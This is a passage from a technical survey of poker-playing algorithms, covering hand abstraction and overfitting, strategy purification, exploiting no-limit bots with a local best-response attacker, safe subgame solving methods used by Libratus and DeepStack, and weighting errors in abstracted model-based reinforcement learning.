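| Ten groups per round | 57 million | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 groups, earlier groups forgotten | 57 million | 289 | 61 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 5.8 billion | 104 | 41 |

Both columns of each row use the same abstraction. In the first row, at least 212 of the 305 milliblinds, or about 70%, came from preparing for a simplified opponent rather than from the player's own inability to tell hands apart. That share is close to the one in the Leduc model that merged Jacks and Queens. In the second row, a strategy computed in an abstraction with 57 million information sets had an exploitability of 61, well below the 104 that ordinary CFR achieved with an abstraction a hundred times larger.

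This training worked well even with a very crude grouping of hands. A strategy with only two groups per round would fit on a floppy disk, yet its exploitability was 218, lower than that of five of the seven competition programs in the earlier table.

However, the CFR-BR strategies lost to the CFR strategy from the same abstraction, by about 24 to 26 milliblinds per hand with ten groups and 17 to 19 with 9,000. The CFR strategy is an equilibrium of the abstract game, so no strategy from that abstraction can beat it on average. CFR-BR gives up some winnings to guard against attacks that such an opponent cannot make. Both CFR-BR strategies also lost more than their CFR counterparts to the much larger Hyperborean program. A developer who chose strategies by match results would have rejected the ones that were three to five times less exploitable.

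### Missing the model's equilibrium on purpose

Overfitting suggests that the exact equilibrium of an abstract game may be the wrong target, and two experiments deliberately aimed for something else. The program Polaris, which played human professionals in 2008, included strategies from games with slightly altered payoffs. One of these games gave the winner a 7% bonus to encourage aggressive play. The designers expected these strategies to be more exploitable in the real game, but Johanson and colleagues found that the bonus made the strategy slightly less exploitable, at 227 milliblinds per hand compared with 235 without it. They suggest that the altered payoffs may mask some of the errors from abstraction, but they did not test this.

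Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, changed the finished strategy instead. *Purification* makes a program always choose its most probable action. *Thresholding* only removes actions whose probability is below a cutoff, such as 15%, and scales up the rest. They reasoned that small probabilities often reflect quirks of the abstraction or an unfinished solution. They entered two versions of their no-limit program in the 2010 competition, which differed only in this last step. The purified version won the total-winnings event and beat the version with a 15% cutoff by 80 milliblinds per hand.

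Thresholding and purification had mixed effects on exploitability in limit hold'em. A 15% threshold lowered GS6's exploitability from 464 to 318, and full purification lowered it to 350. Hyperborean's exploitability rose at every step, from 235 without either to 259 at the 15% threshold and 437 with full purification. The 235 does not match the 135 in the 2011 paper, and neither paper explains the difference. Ganzfried and colleagues suspect that rounding helps mainly when the abstraction is coarse.

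Purification harms a strategy that has no errors to remove. In Kuhn poker, purifying player two's equilibrium strategy would stop that player from ever calling with a Queen or bluffing with a Jack, which would raise the strategy's exploitability from zero to 2/9 of a chip per hand.

### Bets outside the model

*Action translation* is the rule a no-limit program uses to respond to bets missing from its model. *Hard* translation always matches a given real bet to the same modelled bet, usually the most similar one. *Soft* translation divides the response between the modelled bets on either side, often by choosing one at random, with a higher probability for the closer one.

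Suppose the smallest bet in a program's model is the size of the pot, and the program treats any bet from half the pot to one and a half times the pot as that bet. Calling a pot-sized bet is profitable if the hand wins more than one time in three. The break-even point is one in four for a bet of half the pot, and three in eight for a bet of one and a half times the pot. Because the program responds to all three bets in the same way, an opponent with a strong hand can bet one and a half times the pot and get calls from hands that should fold. When bluffing, the opponent can bet half the pot and get as many folds as a pot-sized bluff would, while risking half as much money.

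The loss may not appear in the solution of the abstract game, because nobody can make those bets there. Computing an exact best response would reveal it, but no-limit hold'em is far too large for that computation.

### A cheap attack on no-limit programs

Lisý and Bowling, in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, replaced the best response with a simple attacker that looks one action ahead. Their *local best response* can ask the program under test how it would play every possible hand, and it works in three steps:

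1. It keeps a probability for each private hand the program might hold. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies each probability by how often the program takes that action with that hand, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.
2. For each bet it is considering, it computes how often the program would fold. If the program does not fold, the attacker assumes that nobody will bet again, and computes how often its own hand would win.
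3. It takes the action with the highest expected gain, or folds if no action has a positive one.

The expected gain from a bet of size a, compared with folding, is

U(a) = f·P + (1 − f)·[w·(P + a) − (1 − w)·(c + a)]

where P is the pot, f is the probability that the program folds, w is the attacker's chance of winning otherwise, and c is what the attacker must pay to match an earlier bet. Suppose the pot is 10 chips, there is no earlier bet, and the attacker is considering a bet of 10. If the program folds half the time and the attacker's hand wins one time in five otherwise, the bet gains 0.5·10 + 0.5·(0.2·20 − 0.8·10) = 3 chips.

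The attacker plays by the rules of poker, so a true best response must win at least as much as it does on average. The attacker's winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. The bound can be loose because the attacker bets as soon as a bet looks profitable. Against a program that always calls, a best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand. The attacker won 34 when it could bet from the start, and 49 when it only called for the first two rounds.

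Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 competition, along with two versions of Hyperborean and a program called Full Cards. Full Cards merges no hands, but its model allows only pot-sized and all-in bets, and it plays with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200. The figures are the attacker's winnings in milliblinds per hand.

| Attacker's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
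|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Bets in the program's own model, last two rounds | 4,743 | 4,789 | | | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Each of the four competition programs could be exploited for more than 3,180 milliblinds per hand, with 97.5% confidence. A player who folded every hand would have lost 750. Yet the matches among the top three programs of 2016 were each decided by fewer than 24 milliblinds per hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in that competition but lost more to the attacker. The best limit programs had done much better than always folding on the same kind of measure. The stakes probably explain part of the difference, since one bad decision in this no-limit game can lose 200 big blinds.

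Both Hyperborean programs lost more than 4,700 milliblinds per hand even when the attacker used only bets that their own models contained, so translation played no part. Lisý and Bowling conclude that merging hands caused considerably more of the measured loss than leaving out bets. Their test does not distinguish between the loss caused by merging the player's own hands and the loss caused by preparing for an opponent with merged hands, and the CFR-BR results suggest that the second may be large.

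Full Cards shows how much damage missing bets can do on their own. An exact best response that uses only the bets in its model wins 90 milliblinds per hand, which is a very good result for Full Cards. The local attacker lost 536 with the same bets, so a negative score in this test is not evidence of safety. With 56 bet sizes, the attacker won 2,403. It won 1,849 with only the minimum bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in. Soft translation reduced the 2,403 loss to 1,981, with a margin of error of 224.

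Lisý and Bowling thought that closely approximating equilibrium in no-limit hold'em would need a substantially different approach. DeepStack and Libratus used such an approach, solving parts of the game again during play.

### Newer ways to group hands

*Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that Libratus and its multiplayer successor, Pluribus, still merged hands, grouping them by how their strength might develop as more public cards appeared. This method ignores how a hand reached its present strength, which becomes a serious limitation late in the game. After the last public card, a hand's strength can no longer change, so the method can compare hands only by their chances of winning, tying or losing against the 990 hands an opponent could hold. Fu and colleagues counted the classes of hands that such methods can distinguish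 at that point. Merging only equivalent suits leaves 2.4 billion classes, but even the finest grouping by present and future strength has only 20,687, down from 2.3 million one card earlier. Taking the earlier rounds into account raises the count after the last card to 639 million.

In *KrwEmd*, Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared methods with the same number of groups, because a finer grouping could do better simply by having more groups. Their method describes a hand by its chances of winning, tying and losing in the current round and each earlier one, then groups hands with similar records. In the three-round game from their earlier experiments, it gave less exploitable strategies than grouping by present and future strength, both at 3,957 final-round groups and at 396. With 396 groups, it did best when the latest round counted most. The methods ranked in the same order whether or not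 the opponent was simplified, though overfitting did appear when both players were simplified.

*No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) found much less difference in the same game. It compared KrwEmd with two standard methods, and all three performed at a comparable level. It is therefore uncertain how much remembering earlier rounds helps when the number of groups is fixed.

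Strength against a random hand also doesn't account for what a player's cards rule out for the opponent. Suppose the public cards include three hearts and a player holds the ace of hearts with a useless second card. The hand is weak, but the opponent cannot have the best flush, so this hand is a better bluff than other weak hands. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) captures such differences by first running a few iterations of CFR without merging any hands, then grouping hands by how much each is worth at every decision point. The strategy is still poor at this stage, but the order of the hands settles early. After ten iterations, its rank correlation with the order after 50,000 was above 0.996.

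In final-round endgames of no-limit hold'em with 200 groups, the standard method of grouping hands by winning chances gave an exploitability of 0.19% of the pot. Using 500 such iterations instead lowered it to 0.14%, while using ten gave 0.20%. The gain was much larger in a variant with two sets of public cards, where no single ranking describes a hand's strength and exploitability fell from 0.18% to 0.03%. The method requires running CFR on the game without merging, and full no-limit hold'em is too large for that.

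Other researchers have tried to avoid poker-specific measures without solving the game first. Kim and Sandholm treated actions as words and records of play as text, then grouped actions that a language-processing method placed close together. This produced effective abstractions but did not beat methods designed for particular games. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang gave a large language model the rules and asked it to propose and score relevant features of each hand, such as how easily later cards could beat it. In the two no-limit endgames from the previous section, which have one card to come, this method was compared with grouping hands by average winning chances. Its strategies were 28% more exploitable with 20 groups and 62% less exploitable with 100. With 50 groups, a standard method that also accounts for how much the last card could change a hand's strength did clearly better.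 Its exploitability was 0.5% of the pot, against 1.4% for the language model's method, in one endgame and 2.5% against 4.8% in the other.

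## Solving the reached part of the game again in more detail

A chess program doesn't need to work out a strategy for the whole game in advance. It can search forward from the current position, because the best move depends only on that position. Poker programs could save a lot of work in the same way. By the third betting round, most of the game can no longer be reached, and what remains may be small enough to solve without merging any hands. *Subgame solving* is meant to take advantage of this. The program starts with a blueprint, and at some point during play it computes a more detailed strategy for the *subgame*, the part of the game that can still follow. In poker, a subgame includes every pair of private hands that fits the public cards and the betting so far.

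With hidden information, though, the best strategy in a subgame can depend on parts of the game that play never reached.

### A subgame that cannot be solved alone

Brown and Sandholm show the problem with a small game called Coin Toss. A fair coin lands Heads or Tails, and only player one sees it. Player one can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 on average if it is Heads and loses $0.50 if it is Tails. If player one plays instead, player two guesses how the coin landed. A correct guess costs player one $1, and a wrong guess earns player one $1. Player two can also forfeit, which gives player one $1 and is never a good idea.

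Suppose player two guesses Heads with probability h and Tails with probability t. Playing is then worth 1 − 2h to player one when the coin is Heads and 1 − 2t when it is Tails. Player one picks the better of selling and playing for each coin, so a best response earns

½·max(0.5, 1 − 2h) + ½·max(−0.5, 1 − 2t)

If player two always guesses Heads, this comes to 0.75. Always guessing Tails lowers it to 0.25, and guessing Heads a quarter of the time and Tails three-quarters of the time lowers it to 0. Player two can't get it any lower, since player one can always sell and break even. The value of the game is therefore 0, so the formula gives player two's exploitability directly.

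If the sale prices are swapped, so that Tails is the coin worth selling, player two's best strategy becomes guessing Heads three-quarters of the time. Inside the subgame, player two still faces the same guess with the same payoffs, so a program that used only the subgame could not find the right answer in both cases.

### Assuming the opponent followed the blueprint

In one example, player two has a poor blueprint strategy of guessing Heads half the time, guessing Tails a quarter of the time and forfeiting otherwise. Player one's best response is to sell Heads and play Tails, which earns 0.5. Under the blueprint, however, player one plays three-quarters of the time when the coin lands Heads and half the time when it lands Tails.

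A simple way to try to improve player two's guess is to assume that player one follows the blueprint. Researchers call this *unsafe* subgame solving, because it can leave a program more exploitable than its blueprint. Under that assumption, the coin is Heads with probability 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 3/5 when player one plays, so player two should always guess Heads. In the model, player two then goes from losing 0.2 to winning 0.2 each time player one plays. But a real player one can still sell when the coin is Heads and play when it is Tails, which now earns 0.75 instead of 0.5.

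Solving a subgame again can produce an exploitable strategy even when the blueprint is accurate. *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) proves this with a version of rock-paper-scissors where player one chooses first, in secret. If the blueprint has player one play the exact equilibrium strategy, choosing each move a third of the time, every reply by player two breaks even. A solver can therefore correctly return "always rock" as player two's solution to the subgame, even though player one could beat it every time by playing paper.

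Unsafe solving works when an opponent can exploit every strategy that is badly exploitable in the full game by changing only their play within the subgame, because a solver restricted to the subgame can then detect the weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, player one has no moves left in the subgame and so cannot punish anything there. Poker falls between these two cases. Ganzfried and Sandholm used unsafe solving for the last betting round of no-limit hold'em, grouping hands by how they fared against the hands an opponent was likely to hold at that point. This significantly improved their program's results against the strongest entrants in the 2013 competition.

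### Giving the opponent a way out

*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) introduced the first method with a guarantee, now known as *Resolving*. Before the subgame begins, the solver adds an imaginary decision for player one, who may enter the subgame or leave and collect a fixed payoff. That payoff is what player one could earn in the subgame with a best response to player two's blueprint. The solver no longer has to assume which coins player one plays. If the new strategy gives player one more with either coin than the blueprint did, player one will enter with that coin.

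In Coin Toss, the payoff for leaving is 0 with Heads and 0.5 with Tails. Player two has to keep the value of entering at or below these amounts:

- with Heads: 1 − 2h ≤ 0, so h must be at least 1/2
- with Tails: 1 − 2t ≤ 0.5, so t must be at least 1/4

Guessing Heads every time breaks the second condition. In rock-paper-scissors, where all three payoffs are zero at equilibrium, only an even mix of the three moves meets the conditions.

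Burch and colleagues prove that a strategy meeting such conditions is no more exploitable than the blueprint. The proof covers two-player zero-sum games in which players never forget what they knew. It also requires exact payoffs for leaving and an exact solution of the enlarged subgame, and errors in either can make the strategy more exploitable.

"Safe" in this literature means no worse than the blueprint, which may still be bad. The blueprint in Coin Toss meets both conditions, so the solver can return it unchanged, including its forfeits. Player one's best response earns between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on which solution the solver finds. The main purpose of Resolving was to let a program discard the strategy for a subgame, keep only the values at its start, and rebuild an equally safe strategy when needed, rather than to improve on the blueprint.

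*Maxmargin* solving tries to improve on the blueprint by making the smallest *margin* as large as it can. The margin for a coin is how much the new strategy reduces player one's value of entering with it, compared with the blueprint. If player two guesses Heads with probability h and Tails with probability t, the margins in Coin Toss are 2h − 1 for Heads and 2t − 0.5 for Tails. Both equal 1/4 when player two guesses Heads 5/8 of the time and Tails 3/8 of the time. Player one's best response enters only with Tails, which comes up half the time, so its value falls by 1/8, from 0.5 to 0.375.

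### Spending the opponent's mistakes

Maxmargin still defends too heavily against Heads. Player one can sell Heads for 0.5, while playing it against the blueprint is worth 0. Playing Heads would therefore be a mistake that loses player one 0.5, an amount Brown and Sandholm call a *gift*. Player two can let the value of playing Heads rise by up to 0.5 without making it better than selling, and can use this freedom to defend better against Tails.

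*Reach* subgame solving adds the gift to the payoff for leaving. If selling ends the game at once, that payoff rises from 0 to 0.5 for Heads and stays at 0.5 for Tails. Maximising the smallest margin now means guessing each side half the time, and player one's best response earns 0.25.

The program must not use the same gift twice. Suppose that after player one plays, a public coin toss sends the game into one of two identical subgames. If the program re-solves only one of them, it can let the value of a Heads coin there rise by 1, because play reaches that subgame only half the time, so the average rise is 0.5. But a program that re-solves whichever subgame it reaches is in effect re-solving both. If it allowed a rise of 1 in each, playing Heads would be worth 1, more than the 0.5 from selling it. It has to divide the gift, for example by allowing a rise of 0.5 in each.

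A gift may also turn out not to exist. If selling leads to further play that the program also re-solves, selling a Heads coin may earn only 0.25. Brown and Sandholm therefore count only a lower bound on each gift. They prove that, with this precaution, Reach-Maxmargin guarantees at least as large an improvement as Maxmargin.

### Replacing the blueprint's values with estimates

All these conditions compare the new strategy with what player one could earn against the blueprint, so a bad blueprint limits how good the new strategy can be. Suppose the payoffs for leaving were instead what player one would earn by playing each coin against the best possible player two, which is 0.5 with Heads and −0.5 with Tails. The conditions would then become h ≥ 1/4 and t ≥ 3/4, and only the optimal strategy would satisfy them.

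| Method in Coin Toss | Heads | Tails | Forfeit | Player one's best-response value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Resolving | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Exact equilibrium payoffs (optimum) | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody knows those payoffs without solving the game, but an abstraction may estimate them well even when its strategy is poor. In a two-round version of no-limit hold'em, player two wins about 37 milliblinds per hand under perfect play. An abstraction 0.02% of the size of the game gave an estimate of 35, although an opponent could win 112 against its strategy for player one.

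If Maxmargin solving uses estimates that are all within Δ of the true values, the resulting strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest achievable by changing only the subgames. The proof excludes games with private actions. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one is not relative to the blueprint, so bad estimates can leave the program with a worse strategy than the one it started with.

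Treating an estimate as exact can also lead to poor choices. Suppose the solver estimates that two of player one's hands are worth 1 and 10. One new strategy for player two would reduce these values to 0.99 and 9.99, and another would change them to 1.01 and 0. The rules above favour the first strategy, because the second breaks one condition by 0.01. Brown and Sandholm replace each fixed payoff with a random one centred on the estimate, which player one sees and player two does not. Tiny violations then matter little, and the solver picks the second strategy.

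### How much the methods helped

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods on small versions of no-limit hold'em. In Large Flop Hold'em, the game ends after the betting that follows the first three public cards. Each betting sequence at that stage has 1,286,792 information sets, which the blueprints merged into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. The solver then worked on the subgame after those three cards without merging any information sets. The table gives exploitability in milliblinds per hand.

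| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.41 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.59 | 38.22 | 396.8 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.11 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.89 | 19.50 |
| Reach-Maxmargin, gifts divided | 134.0 | 72.22 | 18.80 |
| Resolving with estimates | 52.62 | 41.93 | 30.09 |
| Estimates, random payoffs and undivided gifts | 49.13 | 37.22 | 8.777 |

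With the two coarser blueprints, unsafe solving did much better than any method that guarantees safety. With the most detailed blueprint, it produced a strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint itself. Going from 2,000 groups to 30,000 cut the blueprint's exploitability to a quarter but made the final strategy ten times as exploitable. This failure wasn't typical, since in a smaller version of the same game, unsafe solving with 30,000 groups reduced exploitability to 0.55, the best result of any method.

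The 8.777 comes from a method without the safety guarantee. It relies on estimates and gives each subgame the whole gift instead of a share, even though there are 1,755 possible sets of three public cards, counting sets that differ only by a swap of suits as one. In another test, Reach-Maxmargin worked best with gifts scaled up about 1,000 times, but scaling them up 100,000 times did worse than ignoring gifts. The best result with the guarantee was an exploitability of 18.80, still less than half the blueprint's.

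### Answering bets the model left out

Subgame solving can also replace action translation, in which the program treats an unfamiliar bet as a familiar one. Translation errors carry over into later decisions. In an example from Ganzfried and Sandholm, the pot is 5,000 chips and each player has 17,500 left. The opponent bets 10,000, and the program treats this as 5,000 and calls. It then plays on as if the pot were 15,000 and each player had 12,500 left, when the pot is really 25,000 and each player has 7,500 left.

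In *nested* subgame solving, the program adds the opponent's actual bet to its model and solves the subgame that follows. The program does this again if the opponent later makes another unfamiliar bet. It sets the payoff for leaving to what the opponent could have earned with the bets already in the model. This works if the model contains a few good bets, because adding another well-chosen bet size then barely increases what a strong opponent can earn. If the model lacks an important bet, the estimate is wrong, and the program has no guarantee of safety.

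To test this, Brown and Sandholm built a two-round game with bets of half the pot, three-quarters of the pot and the whole pot. One player's model lacked the middle size but merged no hands, so any loss came from the missing bet. When that player responded by translation, its strategy was exploitable for 1,465 milliblinds per hand. Nested solving with Reach-Maxmargin reduced this to 119.1, and the weakest nested method reduced it to 150.2.

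### Libratus and DeepStack

Brown and Sandholm used these techniques in Libratus. The program played the early part of each hand from a blueprint for an abstraction of no-limit hold'em. When a hand reached the third betting round, it solved the rest of the game without merging hands, and solved it again after each further bet by its opponent. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading specialists, who divided $200,000 according to their results. It won by 147 milliblinds per hand. Two years earlier, the abstraction-based program Claudico had lost to a team of professionals by 91 milliblinds per hand.

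*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that has no stored blueprint and solves the game again from the current public situation every time it has to act. Between decisions, the program keeps only two lists. One gives the probability that it would hold each private hand, given how it has acted so far. The other limits what the opponent should be able to earn with each of their hands, and this limit serves as the payoff for leaving. The program updates the lists when it acts or when a new card appears. An opponent's bet changes neither list, so the program never has to translate the bet and starts from the real pot.

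Early in a hand, even the subgame is far too large to solve to the end, so DeepStack looks a few actions ahead and then uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth to each player. The network's input must include how likely each player is to hold each hand, because the value of a hand depends on how the players reached that point, whereas a chess position can have one estimated value. One network was trained on 10 million randomly generated situations with four public cards on the table, and another on a million with three.

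If the network's errors are smaller than ε and the solver runs T iterations of CFR, Moravčík and colleagues prove that exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The program that played people doesn't satisfy the theorem, though. To act within about five seconds, it considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, which voids the guarantee. It also sorts hands into 1,000 groups before passing them to the network. So DeepStack still removes actions and merges situations, but it does so only when predicting what comes next. When it chooses an action, it knows its exact cards and the exact pot.

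Thirty-three professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack in late 2016. It won 492 milliblinds per hand, or 486 after adjusting for luck. Only 11 players completed the 3,000 hands requested, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. These results don't show that DeepStack is stronger than Libratus, because Libratus faced different and probably tougher opponents.

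Neither match measured exploitability, but Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack against Lisý and Bowling's local attacker, which had won more than 3,000 milliblinds per hand from each of four competition programs. The attacker lost more than 350 per hand to DeepStack under a variety of settings. This doesn't show that DeepStack is safe from exploitation, because the same attacker also lost to Full Cards until it could use bets missing from that program's model.

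### Choosing among equally safe solutions

In Coin Toss, Resolving accepts solutions that let player one earn anything from 0.25 to 0.5. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that this is a general problem. In the enlarged subgame, player one can take an imaginary exit every time, in which case player two's behaviour after an entry doesn't affect the result and the solver need not improve it. The real game has no such exit, so player two has to use the resulting strategy against whatever player one does.

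Their remedy is to make player one enter with every hand with at least a small probability, which shrinks towards zero. The solver then has to find a sensible reply to each entry, while the payoffs for leaving still keep the strategy safe. Kubíček and colleagues suggest using the blueprint's probabilities to set how common each kind of entry should be. This brings back the assumption behind unsafe solving, but only to choose among solutions that are already safe.

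They tested the idea on Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel (a bidding game) and a version of Liar's Dice, using 45 blueprints of varying quality for each game. The refinement sometimes more than halved exploitability. With poor blueprints, combining it with Resolving worked about as well as unsafe solving. As the blueprints improved, unsafe solving became less reliable, much as it had in Large Flop Hold'em.

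The choice of weights matters, and Coin Toss shows how weak the guarantee is. In that game, the blueprint has player one play Heads more often than Tails, so weighting the entries this way leads player two to guess Heads three-quarters of the time and Tails a quarter. Player two stops forfeiting, but player one's best response still earns 0.5, the same as against the blueprint.

Kubíček and colleagues also argue that Maxmargin is not always better than Resolving, contrary to the common view. When the blueprint is bad, Maxmargin can rule out the best strategies because it requires the largest minimum improvement over that blueprint. In Coin Toss, Resolving allows guessing each side half the time, which limits player one to 0.25, while Maxmargin's only solution lets player one get 0.375. DeepStack's builders had noticed that Resolving worked better in early experiments, and researchers had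 usually attributed this to imperfect value estimates.

### When players share little knowledge

These methods need a list of every situation that could matter to the players' reasoning. A poker player, for example, must consider what cards the opponent might hold, what cards the opponent thinks the player might hold, and so on. In two-player hold'em, the list is limited to about 1.6 million pairs of hands because everyone sees the bets and the public cards. In dark chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. A player may have to consider ten million positions, and adding those the opponent might consider possible can raise the number to 10¹⁴ or more.

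In *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, Zhang and Sandholm (2021) keep only the positions that the player still considers possible and assume that the player would follow the blueprint everywhere else. This makes the problem manageable, but it can be unsafe even when the solver includes the payoffs for leaving.

Suppose a player learns a random number from 1 to 100, then plays heads or tails against an opponent who doesn't know the number and wins by matching. The blueprint plays heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, so an opponent who always plays heads wins 0.04 of the stake on average. When the number is 37, the solver treats the play for the other 99 numbers as fixed and always plays tails on 37, because heads is slightly too common overall. It makes the same correction for every other number, so the player always plays tails and loses the whole stake each time to an opponent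 who also always plays tails.

Zhang and Sandholm offer several ways to restore safety. A program can save each new solution in its blueprint and use it only in later games, or it can restrict in advance which situations it re-solves. They also prove that a program that does neither still has a weaker guarantee if its blueprint is already an exact equilibrium strategy. No equilibrium strategy of the opponent can exploit the result, so an opponent can exploit it only by becoming exploitable too.

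In experiments with deliberately weakened blueprints, the method without these safeguards reduced exploitability in nine of ten games. With payoffs ranging from −1 to 1, exploitability fell sharply in Kuhn poker, from 0.0124 to 0.0015, and slightly in Leduc hold'em, from 0.0207 to 0.0191. The exception was a toy matching game, where it rose from 0.0013 to 0.0098. Their dark chess program, which had no blueprint and judged positions with an ordinary chess engine, lost 9–1 to the top-rated human. In 2026, Kubíček and colleagues listed dark chess among the games in which subgame solving had made superhuman play possible.

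### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever the opponent gains comes from the player who re-solved. With three players, this is not necessarily true, because one opponent's gain can come from the other. Suppose player one changes strategy in a way that moves a dollar from player two to player three. Player two may now have a reason to change strategy as well, but checking whether player two can earn more than before would not reveal a problem. The only warning sign is player three's gain. Pluribus, which plays six-player poker, re-solved subgames without any safety guarantee.

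Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, give a test that a program can run after it has computed a new strategy and before it plays it. They measure the *gap*, the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. The new gap is at most

old gap + A + ε + M + Θ

Here A is what the player who re-solves could gain in the subgame if the others kept to the blueprint, and ε is the part of that gain the new strategy misses. M is the total, across opponents, of how much more each could earn in the subgame than the amount set by the blueprint. Θ is a limit on how much the new strategy can change the players' total winnings, and it is zero in poker unless the house takes a cut. The program keeps its blueprint if a bound of this kind allows the gap to rise by more than a chosen tolerance.

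Standard Resolving raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes in 29% of updates in three-player Kuhn poker and 2% in three-player Leduc hold'em. This is partly because the usual opt-out construction doesn't account for how the other opponents' actions affect which hands are likely. The test rejected every harmful update in both games, but it also rejected many harmless ones. It approved 41% of all standard updates in Kuhn poker and 86% in Leduc. With six players, the test took about 27 seconds, while the solving took 170 minutes.

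Li and Huang's theorem requires the solver to follow the subgame to its end. It doesn't cover programs that stop after a few moves and estimate the rest, as programs must in large games.

### Looking ahead in a learned game

DeepStack and Libratus had the exact rules of poker. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) extends subgame solving to a program that has to learn the game from records of play. The program, LAMIR, trains neural networks to predict the legal moves, the rewards and what each player will know next. It also learns to merge information sets so that each player has at most a fixed number of them in any public situation. During play, it builds a small game from these predictions, solves it a few moves deep with a variant of CFR, and carries the resulting values forward as payoffs for leaving the next subgame.

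Merging lets LAMIR look ahead in games where some decisions involve more than 10¹⁸ possible states. Kubíček and Lisý tested it against Regularised Nash Dynamics, a training method behind an expert-level Stratego program that does no search during play. In versions of Goofspiel with 10, 13 and 15 cards, LAMIR won between 54% and 80% of the time. The best way to merge depended on the size of the game. When LAMIR grouped situations by their legal moves, it won 80% of the time with 15 cards but 54% with 10. With 10 cards, it won 62% of the time when it grouped them by the trained strategy instead.

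In the five-card game, the researchers could measure exploitability exactly. With enough groups, LAMIR was less exploitable than the strategy trained alongside it. Even with 30 groups, enough to keep every information set separate, its exploitability stayed above zero, mainly because the network mispredicted rewards.

LAMIR isn't designed for games with chance events such as card deals, because its model doesn't represent them. Merging can also make a player in the model forget something they knew, and CFR then isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium outside a limited class of games. Libratus merged hands in its blueprint and separated them again when it solved a subgame, but LAMIR solves its subgames with both players' situations still merged. In Leduc hold'em, most of the exploitability came from preparing for an opponent whose situations were merged, and we can't tell from Kubíček and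 Lisý's win rates in the larger games whether the same is true of LAMIR.

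## Merged states and predictions that fail when behaviour changes

Merging states can cause bad decisions even when a system acts alone and has no opponent to model, because the predictions for a merged state depend on how the system was behaving when it gathered the data.

Suppose an agent can take one of two routes. Route 1 leads to a place x and gives a reward of −0.2. Route 2 leads to a place y and gives a reward of 0. On arrival the agent can go or stay. Going gives a reward of 1 at x and −2 at y, and staying gives 0 at both. The best plan is to take route 1 and then go, for a total reward of 0.8.

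In the past, the agent took route 1 nine times in ten and always went rather than stayed. It earned 0.8 on each route 1 trip and lost 2 on each of the others, for an average of 0.52. A designer builds a model from these records and merges x and y into a single state. Nine arrivals in ten were at x, so the average payoff for going from the merged state is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. The designer already knows that staying pays nothing.

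| Plan | Return in the model | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1, go | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Route 2, go | 0.7 | −2 |
| Route 1, stay | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Route 2, stay | 0 | 0 |

The model reproduces the agent's past average exactly, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, so a designer who checked it against that average would find no error. But both routes lead to the same state in the model, so route 1 appears to reduce the reward for no benefit. A planner that uses the model therefore picks route 2 and "go", for which the model predicts 0.7, and loses 2. The 0.7 was the correct average for nine arrivals at x to every one at y, but an agent that always takes route 2 never arrives at x.

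### How past behaviour sets the weights

Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write out what a system learns when it records only merged states. Let S be a merged state and let N(s, a) be the number of times the agent took action a in the real state s. Each real state in S then has the weight

ω(s, a) = N(s, a) / Σ N(u, a), summing over all states u in S

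The learned model's reward for action a, and its probability of moving to another merged state S′, are averages with these weights:

R(S, a) = Σ ω(s, a) · R(s, a)

P(S′ | S, a) = Σ ω(s, a) · P(S′ | s, a)

Both sums run over the states s in S, and P(S′ | s, a) is the real probability of moving from s to any state in S′. In the two-route problem, the weights for going are 0.9 for x and 0.1 for y.

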